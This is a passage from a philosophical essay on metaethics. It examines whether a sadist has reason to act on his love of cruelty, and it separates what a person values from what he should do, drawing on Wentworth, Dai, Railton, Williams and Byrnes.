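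A critic has to reject step 4. Denying step 2 by calling the pleasure a fault in the man's reward system doesn't help much, because Dai could add that cruelty fits everything else that has ever pleased him. Denying step 1 doesn't help much either. If we refused to call his love of cruelty a value, he would still love it, and someone who accepted step 4 could say that what he should do depends on what he loves.

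Wentworth offers no argument for step 4. One reader complained that the essay gives no reason to base our actions on yearning when we could also rely on principles, commitments, laws, debate and advice from other people. Philosophers also held the claim in step 4 long before anyone compared values to Harry Potter, and Joyce's original argument for error theory uses a very similar premise about reasons.

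The hyphens in Wentworth's answer matter because "should" has two senses. We can say that a burglar should wear gloves, meaning only that gloves would serve his aims. In this sense, nearly everyone can agree that the sadist should torture animals, and step 4 isn't needed. People disagree only if "should" means what he ought to do, all things considered.

Wentworth's seeming confidence worried Dai. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, written partly in response to this exchange, Dai recalls an assignment from his cryptography internship. Someone at his company had invented a random-number generator and wanted to use it instead of a standard one. Dai had no experience of breaking such things, but he soon found a way to predict its output. Philosophers rarely get such clear proof that they are wrong. Critics can usually only find an unwelcome consequence, which a determined philosopher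 can always accept. A commenter added that accepting repugnant conclusions is less of a virtue in ethics than elsewhere, because ethical theories are based in large part on feelings such as repugnance. So the horror most of us feel at the cruel world is some evidence against step 4, though it doesn't refute it, and Wentworth offers nothing to weigh against that evidence.

### What he values and what he should do

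This debate conflates what a person's values are with whether anyone has reason to act against them. In *Alienation and meta ethics*, an online discussion, one contributor illustrates the difference with Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants only to make paperclips. Agreeing that Clippy wants to make paperclips feels very different from agreeing with Clippy that it should. Similarly, we can agree that a sadist values cruelty but deny that he should be cruel.

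Wentworth and Lorell's theory describes only what a person's values are. Whether those values are fictional makes no difference to the argument about the sadist. Even if neuroscientists found his love of cruelty stored in his brain, and we called his values real, anyone who accepted step 4 would still conclude that he should torture animals. If step 4 is false, he may have a reason to stop whether his values are real or fictional.

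A moral realist, who thinks that some things are wrong whatever anybody values, could therefore accept the whole theory. She would say that the sadist's rewards depict cruelty as valuable, that he really does value it, and that his values are bad. Some realists might find the theory useful. Peter Railton's 1986 paper "Moral Realism" connects what is right with what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. Applying this requires knowing what people's interests are, and a theory of their values could help. The sadist's love of cruelty would be one consideration among many.

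Dai's essay merges the two questions. He says that people can't be wrong about their values if moral claims only express attitudes, a view called noncognitivism. That view might mean that nobody can be mistaken in calling theft wrong, but people can still be mistaken about what they value in Wentworth's sense. For example, the lawyer was wrong about wanting to practise law, and that doesn't depend on what "stealing is wrong" means.

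Some philosophers think that reasons depend on what a person already cares about. Bernard Williams argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. On this view, the sadist may have no reason to stop. But Williams thought we could still call a cruel man selfish and brutal, and the rest of us would have plenty of reasons to protect the animals. Byrnes takes a similar position in *Response to nostalgebraist*. He is a moral anti-realist and accepts that if he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would value causing pain. But he wasn't, so he opposes it and wants other people to join him.

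Byrnes has to give up the claim that the sadist is making a mistake. He doesn't think this claim would help us deal with sadists anyway. He recalls reading that attempts to persuade sociopaths to be kind because it is right only taught them to manipulate people better. A realist can reply that people often fail to recognise reasons they have. For example, a drinker may be wrong to deny that he should see a doctor, even if nobody can persuade him.
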